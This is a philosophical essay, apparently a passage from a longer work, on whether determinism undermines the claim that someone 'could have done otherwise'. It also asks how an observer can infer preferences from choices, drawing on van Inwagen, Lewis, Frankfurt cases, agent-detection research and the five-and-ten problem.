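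*How to Make Beta Better* recounts that van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his definition of having no choice. Under the new definition, a person has a choice about a fact if she can do something after which the fact *might* be false. A tossed coin might land heads or might land tails, so a person who can toss it has a choice about each outcome, and the counterexample no longer works. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* shows that only one of the argument's two premises, which concern the past and the laws of nature, needs the stronger wording. Compatibilists therefore needed a different objection to the argument.

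### What "could have" might mean

In 1912, G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have ordered coffee" often means "she would have ordered coffee if she had chosen to". Determinism doesn't rule this out, because Moore's conditional describes a situation in which she chose differently and so had a different past. If Moore is right, van Inwagen's rule about having no choice fails, because the judge would have raised his hand if he had tried to, even though he would not have changed the past or the laws of nature if he had tried to.

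Van Inwagen answers that he has given reasons for each of his premises. If rewriting a premise in Moore's way makes it false, he concludes that the rewriting has changed its meaning.

A more damaging objection, raised by Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer in the 1960s, is that a person may be unable to make the choice. In Lehrer's example, somebody has a pathological horror of red sweets because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case about Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a dog with blond hair. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks the black one. Moore's analysis implies that she could have picked the blond one, because she would have if she had wanted to, but most people would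 say that she couldn't.

An observer can learn something from Danielle's pick either way. She will probably avoid the blond puppy next time too, so ranking the black one higher predicts her choices well. But the observer would be wrong to think she compared the two dogs and found the black one more appealing. If the alternative to the blond puppy had been one she hardly liked, she would still have taken it.

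Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, try to defend a version of Moore's idea by also requiring that a free act fit the person's personality.

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis asked what else would have been different if the judge had raised his hand. In a deterministic world, either the past would have been different all the way back, or the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis thought that the past would have been the same until shortly before the decision, when a tiny event contrary to our actual laws would have set the judge on another course. He denied that this gives the judge a power to work miracles, because the tiny event would have come before the hand went up, so raising the hand would not have caused it.

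Lewis therefore distinguished a strong and a weak sense of being able to make a law false. In the strong sense, a person can do something that would itself break a law or cause something else to break one. Nobody has that ability, but the judge didn't need it to be able to raise his hand. In the weak sense, a person can do something that he would have done only if a law had been broken somewhere. The judge did need that ability, but it isn't obvious that he lacked it. So neither sense makes both of van Inwagen's last two premises clearly true.

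In *Lewis on what we can do*, Pruss (2010) identifies the principle Lewis has to reject: if I can do something, and something else would be true if I did it, then I can make that other thing happen. There are good independent reasons to doubt it. For example, someone who says "If I were dancing on the French Riviera now, I'd be a lot richer" means that she would have needed the money to get there, not that dancing there would make her richer.

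Van Inwagen answered that free action in a deterministic world would still require an ability to perform miracles. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends Lewis against this charge but thinks his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out such an ability. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject. Lewis was working on an account of ability before he died in 2001. According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle in *Nihil Obstat*, he proposed in his notes that a person is able to do something if and only if nothing robustly prevents it.

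Lewis seems to have shown that the consequence argument isn't a proof, but not that the judge could have raised his hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* points out, it is natural to think that people can do only what is consistent with the actual past and laws, and someone who starts from that belief will not find Lewis's weaker ability enough.

Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith hold that a person's abilities depend on their internal makeup. They treat an ability as a disposition, like the solubility of salt, or as a bundle of dispositions. To test whether Danielle could have picked up the blond puppy, they hold fixed whatever in her produces her choices and ask what she would do in a range of other circumstances. She would not pick up a blond dog in any of them, so she lacks the ability, and this avoids the mistake in Moore's analysis.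 The judge would raise his hand in many of them, so he has the ability. Determinism doesn't change these results, because the circumstances need not share the actual past.

Incompatibilists reply that this kind of ability is too general. If Tim knows how to drive but is stranded miles from any car, he still has the skill but can't drive now. If determinism is true, the judge may likewise have the skill to raise his hand but a past that doesn't allow him to use it. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) also argue that these theories inherit some of the problems of Moore's analysis.

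An observer who sees Tim walking and knows that he can drive would be wrong to conclude that he prefers to walk if he has no car within reach. The inference requires an available car as well as a general ability to drive. But it doesn't obviously require that the past left open whether Tim would take the car.

Perhaps the two sides mean different things by "can". An Estonian who could easily learn Finnish can speak it in one sense, but not in the sense that matters to someone hiring an interpreter today. On this view, a person can do something if doing it is consistent with the relevant facts, and the speaker's purpose determines which facts are relevant. A compatibilist might count only facts about the judge and his surroundings, while an incompatibilist might count the entire past and all the laws of nature. Van Inwagen disagrees, because he thinks both sides are talking about what people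 ordinarily mean by "can" when they deliberate, so one side must be wrong. The observer in the café doesn't have to settle that dispute if the inference from tea to taste doesn't use van Inwagen's sense of "can".

### Acting willingly without an alternative

When the authorities ordered Martin Luther to recant in 1521, he supposedly answered, "Here I stand. I can do no other." If he meant it literally, and a person chooses only when he could do otherwise, then Luther didn't choose to refuse, and his refusal is no evidence of what he cared about. That seems backwards. His refusal is such good evidence because his convictions ruled out everything else. (A similar thing happened with the softmax rule, where a person who always picks the best option reveals which one she prefers but not by how much.)

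A defender of the premise could say that Luther could have done otherwise years earlier, when he formed his character. That may matter for whether he deserves praise, but it makes little difference to someone who wants to know what he valued in 1521.

John Locke described a man without alternatives in 1689. Somebody carries the man, asleep, into a room with a person he has longed to see, and locks the door. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily even though he isn't free to leave.

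The usual reply is that the man in the locked room did two things. He stayed in the room, which he couldn't avoid, and he decided to stay, which he could have avoided by trying the door. An observer should separate these too. His presence is no evidence that he likes the company, because anyone would still be in the locked room an hour later. But his not trying the door can be evidence, because he could have tried it. If nine in ten people who wanted to leave would have tried the handle, and only one in ten who were happy to stay would have, then not trying it is nine times as likely among those who were happy to stay.

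Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tried to remove that alternative as well. He was arguing against the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He begins with Jones, who decides to do something, is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it, and does it. Jones might be someone who would have ignored any threat, or he might have panicked and forgotten his earlier decision. Or he might have been ready to give in to the threat but acted only for his original reasons. An observer who knows about the threat and the act can't tell which it was, and Frankfurt admits that it would usually be hard to know.

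Frankfurt then replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. He might be able to tell because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but this played no part in why he acted. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

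In John Martin Fischer's 1982 version, Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him decide to vote for the Republican if he shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican for his own reasons, so the device never intervenes. Readers usually feel that his vote shows what he wanted.

The earlier probability calculation implies that, with the device in place, Jones's vote is evidence of his preference only if the observer also knows that the device stayed idle. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who prefer the Republican are inclined to vote Republican on the day, as are 5 per cent of people who prefer the Democrat. Without the device, a Republican vote is 19 times as likely from someone who prefers the Republican as from someone who prefers the Democrat. With the device in place, everyone votes Republican, so the ratio is 1 and the vote alone is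 no evidence. If the observer also knows that the device stayed idle, he can tell that Jones was already inclined to vote Republican, and the ratio is 19 again.

Readers of the story find Jones's vote revealing because they know that the device stayed idle. An observer who didn't know about the device would judge Jones correctly, but only by luck, since he would also take a Democrat whom the device had forced to vote Republican for a Republican.

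Jones had no alternative to voting Republican, but his vote still shows what he wanted, given that the device stayed off. The device would probably have switched on if he had preferred the Democrat.

### Whether Frankfurt's cases work

Some philosophers object that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have failed to vote Republican *on his own*. Frankfurt's allies call this a mere "flicker of freedom". If Jones had leaned the other way, the device would have taken over, and it is hard to see how the possibility of becoming Black's puppet could make him responsible for what he actually did. But an observer who can detect whether the device intervened can still use this alternative to infer how Jones leaned. The device's inactivity is evidence because it would have intervened if he had leaned the other way, whether or not he would then have been acting at all.

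The main objection to the cases is a dilemma raised by Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet. Black needs a sign, such as the twitch, to know what Jones is about to do. If the sign guarantees the decision, something before the decision determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism removes responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving it. Either way, the case doesn't show that someone can be responsible without having alternatives.

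Derk Pereboom replied in 2001 with a case about tax evasion. Joe is inclined to claim an illegal deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first came to mind, and even then he might not. Nothing determines in advance whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if one does. None does, and he cheats on his own. Joe couldn't have decided to pay, but nothing that happened beforehand determined that he would cheat. Not all critics are convinced, and some compatibilists also dislike Frankfurt's approach. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin argues that Frankfurt's stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts with the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative.

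The dilemma is a much smaller problem for the observer than for Frankfurt. If the twitch does guarantee Jones's decision, incompatibilists may be right that Jones deserves no blame. But the twitch and the decision both still came from his preference for the Republican. An observer who knows this has found the preference he was looking for.

Black differs from determinism in that he waits in the background and does nothing, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws produce the decision. Alfred Mele's story of Ernie illustrates this. A goddess called Diana knows all the laws and the complete state of the world. She creates a fertilised egg with exactly the constitution needed for it to grow into a man, Ernie, who 30 years later thinks carefully, judges a certain act to be best, and does it. Bert is his exact duplicate in the same circumstances, but no goddess planned his life.

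Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for his act, and Mele's story puts pressure on them to say the same of Bert. Compatibilists can reason in the other direction, from Bert's responsibility to Ernie's. But Ernie's act shows what he values just as well as Bert's does, because each of them did what he judged best and would have acted differently if he had judged differently. If Diana wanted to know what Ernie cared about at 30, she could find out by watching him. (She would learn nothing new, but only because she had worked it all out in advance.)

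### Three counterfactuals

The observer's inference uses three kinds of counterfactual. None of the philosophers discussed above proposed this division.

| What is different | Example | What the observer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | If she had ordered coffee, she would have lain awake | Working out what she stood to gain or lose from each option |
| Her options | If the café had run out of tea, she would have ordered coffee | Ranking the drinks and predicting what she will do when something changes |
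| Her values | If she had cared less about sleep, she would have ordered coffee | Judging whether her order is evidence of what she values, and how strong |

To predict the effects of a tax or a new bus service, economists need to know what people would choose if their options were different. To connect the café customer's order to a reward, an observer needs to know what she thought would follow from a different order, since she acts on her beliefs. If he didn't know that she believed coffee would keep her awake, he could not explain her choice of tea by her wish to sleep. As before, the counterfactual about what she would have ordered if her values were different rules out the planner that ignores values and supplies the probabilities in the café calculation.

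Determinism does rule out the woman ordering coffee given exactly the same past and laws of nature. None of the three counterfactuals describes that situation. If the café had run out of tea, something earlier would have been different too, such as a delivery van breaking down the day before. If she had cared less about sleep, her brain would have been different, and so would whatever made it that way.

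The counterfactual about another act needs more care, because it doesn't specify how she came to order coffee. Perhaps a small violation of the actual laws occurred in her brain a second earlier, as Lewis proposes, or perhaps the past was slightly different all the way back. She drinks the coffee and lies awake either way, so the observer doesn't need to decide between these accounts, at least for choices about drinks.

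A determined outcome can still be informative. If determinism is true, a thermometer that reads 20 degrees could not have read anything else, given the entire past. Its reading is still evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, because it would have read 25 if the room had been at 25. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 is subject to the same laws, but its reading is no evidence, even when it happens to be right, because it does not respond to the temperature.

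An incompatibilist could fairly object that thermometers don't choose anything, and that perhaps nobody in a deterministic world does either, if choosing requires the power to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. But in that sense of "chose", there is no reason to accept that only chosen acts show values, since a determined act can depend on a person's values as closely as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. "Chose" can also mean only that the person weighed the options she noticed and acted on what she cared about. People can do that in a deterministic world, as Luther presumably could. The argument from determinism seems convincing because "chose" can shift from one meaning to the other between its first two premises.

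### Bets on the past and the laws

In some odd cases, an observer cannot ignore the details of what would have been different if the person had acted otherwise. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two such cases, in 2013 and 2014, to criticise causal decision theory, the view that people should choose acts based on what the acts would cause.

In one example, a woman who is certain that determinism is true must take one of two bets on whether the past causes her to take the second bet.

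| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she takes the second bet, the past must have caused her to take it, so the statement is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first bet, the statement is false and she loses $1. Although this makes the second bet look like the obvious choice, causal decision theory recommends the first, because nothing she does can change the past and, whatever the past was like, the first bet pays $9 more.

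Suppose she takes the second bet and wins $1, and an observer wants to know whether she likes money. If he holds the past fixed and allows a small violation of the laws of nature, the statement would still have been true had she taken the first bet, and she would have won $10. She seems to have given up $9, which suggests that she dislikes money. If he instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, she would have lost $1 on the first bet. Refusing it left her $2 better off, which suggests that she likes money.

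Keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary can also mislead a chooser by making an act look like a way of controlling ancient history. Ahmed's other case raises a problem for keeping the past fixed. Someone who is almost certain that a particular set of deterministic laws is true can bet for or against them, for the same prize. She bets that they are true, which is plainly sensible if she wants the prize, and she wins. On Lewis's view, though, if she had bet against them, something would have violated them shortly beforehand, so they would have been false and she would have won that bet too. An observer who reasons this way will think that her two options were equally good, and that her bet shows nothing about whether she wanted to win.

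In both cases, the observer can recover her values only if he knows how she compared the bets. If she took the second bet because she expected to win a dollar by it and lose one otherwise, she likes money. The observer needs this fact about how she decides, just as he needs to know whether she gives in to temptation. But he doesn't have to imagine her making the other bet with the whole past and all the laws of nature unchanged, which would be a contradiction and wouldn't tell him anything about what she wanted.

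When someone orders tea in a café, what she gets doesn't depend on what the world was like before she was born, so the rival readings agree about her choice. But people sometimes act because of what an act would indicate rather than what it would cause. In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, students held an arm in painfully cold water. Some had heard that tolerating the cold longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart and a long life, and others had heard the opposite. The students tended to hold out for longer or shorter, whichever they had heard was the healthy sign, although this couldn't improve their hearts. An observer who considered only the effects of the act might have concluded that some of them enjoyed the cold.

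### Why chance would not help

David Hume in the eighteenth century and R. E. Hobart in 1934 argued that acts would be less informative about a person if they happened by chance than if they were determined. On their view, an act belongs to a person because his character, desires and beliefs caused it. If his arm goes up without any cause, he didn't raise it, and the movement has no more to do with him than a twitch. Hobart concluded that free will requires determination.

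Their argument about freedom and responsibility has a precise counterpart for the observer. Suppose people choosing between tea and coffee order the one they prefer with probability 0.99. A tea order is then 0.99/0.01 = 99 times as likely from someone who prefers tea as from someone who prefers coffee. An observer who began 50 per cent sure that the woman prefers tea is 99 per cent sure after she orders it. If chance plays a larger part and the probability is 0.6, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the observer becomes only 60 per cent sure. At 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the observer learns nothing about her preference from her order.

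More observation can make up for some of this. If the woman's orders are independent of one another, an observer at 0.6 needs to see 12 more teas than coffees to be as sure as a single order would make him at 0.99. A tea lover at 0.6 averages one more tea than coffee every five visits, so he would typically have to watch her for about 60 visits. At 0.5, more observation wouldn't help, because she would be equally likely to order either drink whichever she preferred.

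Van Inwagen objects that Hobart's argument fails because determinism can be false without any event being uncaused. A cause might make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. He sees no reason to think a movement is random just because physics and the distant past don't completely determine it. Kane has developed a theory of free choice along these lines, in which a person's reasons cause her decision but leave some chance that she will decide differently.

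This seems right as far as the inference is concerned. At 0.99, the woman's taste doesn't determine her order, but her order is still excellent evidence of her taste. So the observer needs her order to depend on her values fairly reliably, but he doesn't need determinism. He also gets the same ratio whether her occasional coffee is due to real chance in her brain or to a bad night he doesn't know about. Chance weakens the evidence only when it comes between her taste and her orders. If a random event in childhood gave her a taste for tea and her orders have followed that taste ever since, they reveal it as well as they would if her parents had taught it to her.

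Hume and Hobart's argument also can't show that determinism is enough. Determinism means that the complete past and the laws of nature settle what a person does, and her values are a tiny part of that past. A woman might order tea whenever the clock on the till shows an even number of minutes and coffee otherwise, whichever she prefers. The past settles every order she makes, but a tea lover and a coffee lover with this habit would order the same drink at the same time, so the ratio is 1.

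Similarly, the heavily trained rats that kept pressing the lever obeyed the same laws of physics as the less practised rats, but their pressing no longer depended on how much they wanted the food.

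## What an alternative is when the mechanism is fully known

Suppose an observer understands the woman's brain so completely that he can predict every order she will ever place. He knew last week that she would order tea this morning. The methods described so far involve comparing her tea with the coffee she could have ordered, but if he already knew she would order tea, it is no longer obvious what it means to say she could have ordered coffee.

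Four cases can test the possible answers. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees. A route-finding program works out the quickest way from a house to a station. A doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap, and the leg kicks. The woman in the café orders tea. The observer can predict all four. Most people would say that the woman had an alternative and the leg didn't, and would probably be less sure about the program and the thermostat.

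### Possibility at the level of agents

In a comment on Worley's research agenda, Charlie Steiner thought that "could have done something else" belongs to descriptions of the world that include agents, not to physics. On this view, an observer finds a special process of deciding by switching to that level of description, not by studying the physics of the brain.

Christian List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) gives a precise version of this idea. Determinism concerns complete physical states, down to the last particle. Psychology describes people much more coarsely, in terms of their beliefs, desires and surroundings. Many physical states therefore correspond to the same psychological state, and they need not all lead to the same act.

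| Physical state at 9:00 | The woman's state in psychological terms | Only possible physical state at 9:01 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly prefers tea, knows both drinks are on sale | 1a | Orders tea |
| 2 | Slightly prefers tea, knows both drinks are on sale | 2a | Orders tea |
| 3 | Slightly prefers tea, knows both drinks are on sale | 3a | Orders coffee |
| 4 | Slightly prefers tea, has heard that the tea has run out | 4a | Orders coffee |

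Each physical state has only one possible successor, so determinism holds. But the psychological state in the first three rows has two possible successors. On List's definition, both tea and coffee are possible for the woman, even if she is in physical state 1.

List states this in terms of histories, which give the state of the world at every time. Under determinism, two physical histories that agree up to some moment agree forever. Each physical state maps to the psychological state it amounts to. Two physical histories that differ from the start can therefore map to psychological histories that agree up to 9:00 and differ at 9:01. An act is possible for a person at 9:00 if she performs it in at least one psychological history that agrees with the actual one up to then.

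List uses this level because the best theories of human behaviour describe people as choosing from several options. Some of these theories predict that removing an option nobody takes will change what people do. List thinks we should therefore believe in people's options, for the same reason that he and Dietrich gave for believing in preferences. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he argues from this that free will is real and emerges at a higher level than physics. He says he would have to give up the claim that people can do otherwise if psychologists found a deterministic theory, in which people's psychological states settled everything they did.

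The obvious objection is that this is only ignorance of detail. An observer who knows that the woman is in physical state 1 knows that she will order tea, and can think coffee is possible only by ignoring that fact. List expects critics to say that he has defined free will into existence by relying on the limits of psychology. He replies that beliefs and desires also appear only in the coarser description, and few people doubt they are real.

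Not everyone accepts this. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions List is committed to, and in it determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an imaginary "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details can matter to what an agent is able to do.

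List's reply seems good as a defence of coarse descriptions, but his kind of possibility isn't much use to an observer who wants to know what the woman values. Her preference is the same in the first three rows, so the difference between tea and coffee comes from physical details unrelated to what she values. The more of those rows lead to coffee, the weaker her order is as evidence of her preference. If they all led to tea, coffee would be impossible for her in List's sense, and her order would reveal her preference perfectly. The observer needs to compare her with a woman in a different psychological state, such as one who prefers coffee.

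Coarse descriptions also allow too many alternatives. A thermostat described only as "in a room at about 20 degrees" might turn the heating on or leave it off, and a knee described only as having "received a tap" might or might not kick. List can exclude both cases, because explaining them doesn't require a theory of agents with options. The route-finding program is harder to classify. Its code and map together determine a single answer, but if we describe it only as looking for a quick way to the station, it could return either of two equally quick routes.

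### Options that a procedure compares

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) looks for alternatives inside the procedure that produces the decision. A simple planning program starts with a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of actions. It collects the situations it could reach through some chain of actions, and it has a plan once these include the goal. The program has to treat every action on its list as available, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that "I could get to San Francisco" expresses the feeling of having found such a chain.

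A planner of this kind has to work out which action it is bound to output. It supposes that it takes each action in turn, predicts the consequences, and picks the action with the best ones. This procedure can be completely deterministic, and it needs all of the suppositions even though all but one turn out to be false. A man can therefore truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff, meaning that he would if he wanted to, even if the state of his brain makes it physically impossible that he will want to. *Possibility and Could-ness* distinguishes this from "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability rather than an option.

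The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed something similar in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). In his account, a deterministic mechanism chooses between actions, but it uses a non-deterministic theory to list them.

Worley complained that Yudkowsky had described only what deciding is like from the inside, which left no way for an outsider to describe a decision, particularly one already made. A reader replied that programmers look at decision procedures from the outside all the time, and gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding method.

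A* keeps track of many partial routes at once. For each one, it adds the minutes used so far to an estimate of the minutes remaining, which must never be higher than the true figure. It then extends the partial route with the lowest total. Suppose the route over the bridge has taken 4 minutes so far and will take at least 5 more, while the route through the tunnel has taken 3 and will take at least 8 more. The program extends the bridge route, because 9 is less than 11, and finds that it takes 10 minutes in all. The tunnel route can't take less than 11, so the program stops and returns the bridge route.

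An engineer who reads the log can see that the program considered the tunnel and ranked it at least a minute worse, and that it never considered a ferry that isn't on its map. The log would be the same even if she had predicted the result in advance. So the reader was right that this kind of "could" doesn't depend on anyone's experience or ignorance.

On this account, the alternatives for the woman in the café are the drinks she considered. Someone who understood her brain completely could see which drinks she compared, so he wouldn't have to infer them from her reactions to price changes. The knee reflex doesn't compare options, because the signal goes from the tendon to the spinal cord and straight back to the thigh muscle. The thermostat doesn't compare actions either, although it does compare two temperatures.

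The account has trouble with sensible behaviour that involves no search. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) mentions the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Similarly, a woman who has ordered tea for years may say "tea" without thinking of coffee, although her habit may reflect many earlier comparisons.

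Comparing options isn't enough either, because the answer might not depend on how they rank. A badly written program could compare the bridge with the tunnel, log both as options, and then return the bridge whatever the result.

### Decisions as settled uncertainty

In the discussion of the puzzle, Worley came to favour a different answer. Making a decision feels, to the person making it, like finding out which world they are in. To an observer, someone else's decision is just the end of the observer's uncertainty about what a part of the world, modelled as an agent, will do. Before the woman speaks, the man behind her in the queue thinks she might order tea or coffee, and once she has ordered, he knows which. On this account, her alternatives are the orders he had not ruled out before she spoke.

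This account suits an ordinary observer, who learns about her taste from her order only if he wasn't already sure of it. But a perfect predictor has no uncertainty, so to him she never decides anything. Less extreme cases are odd too. A barista who has served her for ten years is almost certain what she will order, so her order is hardly a decision to the barista but is one to the man in the queue. Worley originally hoped to describe decisions without referring to what anybody knew at a particular time, which this account doesn't do.

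A defender could reply that perfect prediction is impossible. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* argues that "could" amounts to this impossibility. Results from the theory of computation show that no general method can predict what an arbitrary decision procedure will choose. In general, one has to run the procedure, and it may never stop.

However, these results rule out only a method that works for every possible program, so some programs can still be predicted. A* always finishes on a finite map, so an engineer can run a copy first and know what the original will return. Running the copy doesn't remove the tunnel from the original's options.

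The account also depends heavily on the phrase "models as an agent". A doctor taps a knee because she isn't certain that the leg will kick, and the kick resolves her uncertainty, but the leg didn't decide to kick. The account can exclude this case only if the doctor has some other reason not to model the leg as an agent.

Predicting an order also doesn't change what other people can learn from it. The perfect predictor, like Diana watching Ernie, learns nothing new from the woman's order, but the man in the queue learns as much from it as he would have if nobody had predicted it.

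### Acting differently if acts had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition depends on what would happen under an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system. The paper contrasts a firm that sets a price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably charge a different price if it knew customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

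The paper illustrates the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, it should start going left.

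A perfect predictor can use this account, because he can calculate what the mouse or the woman would do after such a change. The woman could have ordered coffee in the sense that she would have ordered it if she had known it wouldn't keep her awake.

Interventions can also help separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Similarly, a woman who avoids coffee to protect her sleep may value the sleep itself or only being alert at work. If she still avoids coffee the night before a holiday, work can't be the whole reason.

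Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent does the best it can for its goals after every intervention, which people don't do when they give in to temptation. A mouse that always tried to avoid cheese would also respond systematically when the cheese moved, so the experiment alone doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a reward or avoiding it. That conclusion also depends on which planner we assume.

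In the thermostat example, someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters had always cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The knee reflex seems similar. If kicking began to hurt, a tap would still make the leg kick, though evolution might have produced a different reflex if kicking had always been harmful.

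Whether the route-finding program adapts to a change depends on how it works. If roadworks add ten minutes to the bridge and the program's map includes them, A* returns the tunnel. A program that had learned a fixed list of routes from past traffic would keep returning the bridge until someone retrained it. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't, because it no longer adapts.

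### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a less demanding distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, while one who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws would explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

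Orseau and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. It may be a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, or an agent, which mostly does what is best for some goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

probability of agent = (probability of the behaviour from an agent) / (probability from an agent + probability from a device).

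They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it chose each move based on what was in front of it and the direction it had just moved. If it was an agent, it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

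Knowing the whole mechanism doesn't overturn such results. An engineer can list every number in AlphaGo's policy network, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description. A knee reflex is simpler to describe as a rule, while a person choosing lunch is probably simpler to describe in terms of goals. A thermostat is borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this approach. The description of a single choice between left and right is already so short that no goal could shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. However, Orseau and colleagues need only a record of behaviour, while Kenton and colleagues need experiments or a model good enough to replace them.

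*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal. Its tests first measure those abilities on subtasks, then check whether the model uses them in a larger task. A model scores low if it can measure blocks accurately but takes only one rough measurement when the task calls for precision. The toddlers made a similar judgement when they saw the skilful puppet as less kind than the clumsy one after both refused to help. Both judgements require knowing how easily the model or puppet could have done better.

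*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's surroundings in controlled ways to see whether its behaviour still serves the goal, and also examines what the model represents internally.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise Matt MacDermott and colleagues' proposal that a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it does so predicts its behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as searching. A mouse that does run to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a model fits the system.

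This seems partly right. How finely to describe a goal does depend on the observer. Schwarz, for example, wondered whether someone wanted an apple or an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. But experiments can rule out many descriptions, because whether the mouse would turn left if the cheese moved doesn't depend on who is watching. If the mouse ignores bread when it is hungry but runs to any cheese, it doesn't want just any food or only one particular piece of cheese.

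### An act that provably won't happen

Complete knowledge of a mechanism also creates a logical difficulty. An observer who can prove that the woman orders tea can also prove that she does not order coffee, but he still needs a way to reason about what would have followed if she had.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with the *five-and-ten problem*. A program with access to its own code can take either $5 or $10, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a limited time for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

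If the program searches for long enough, it takes the 5, even though it seems obvious that it will take the 10. The relevant statement is "If the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of this statement. The program will find it and take the 5.
2. The program then gets 5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The program doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
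4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the program can prove this fact about it.
5. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that any statement for which one can prove this has a proof.
6. So the statement has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the 5.

The program rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and the proof is valid only because the program rejects the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof.

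Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. If the program assigns zero probability to taking the 10, this is zero divided by zero. Giving the act a small probability makes the answer defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that almost always turns left and predicts that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it also predicts that turning right would go badly. If that prediction is why it almost always turns left, its reasoning is faulty.

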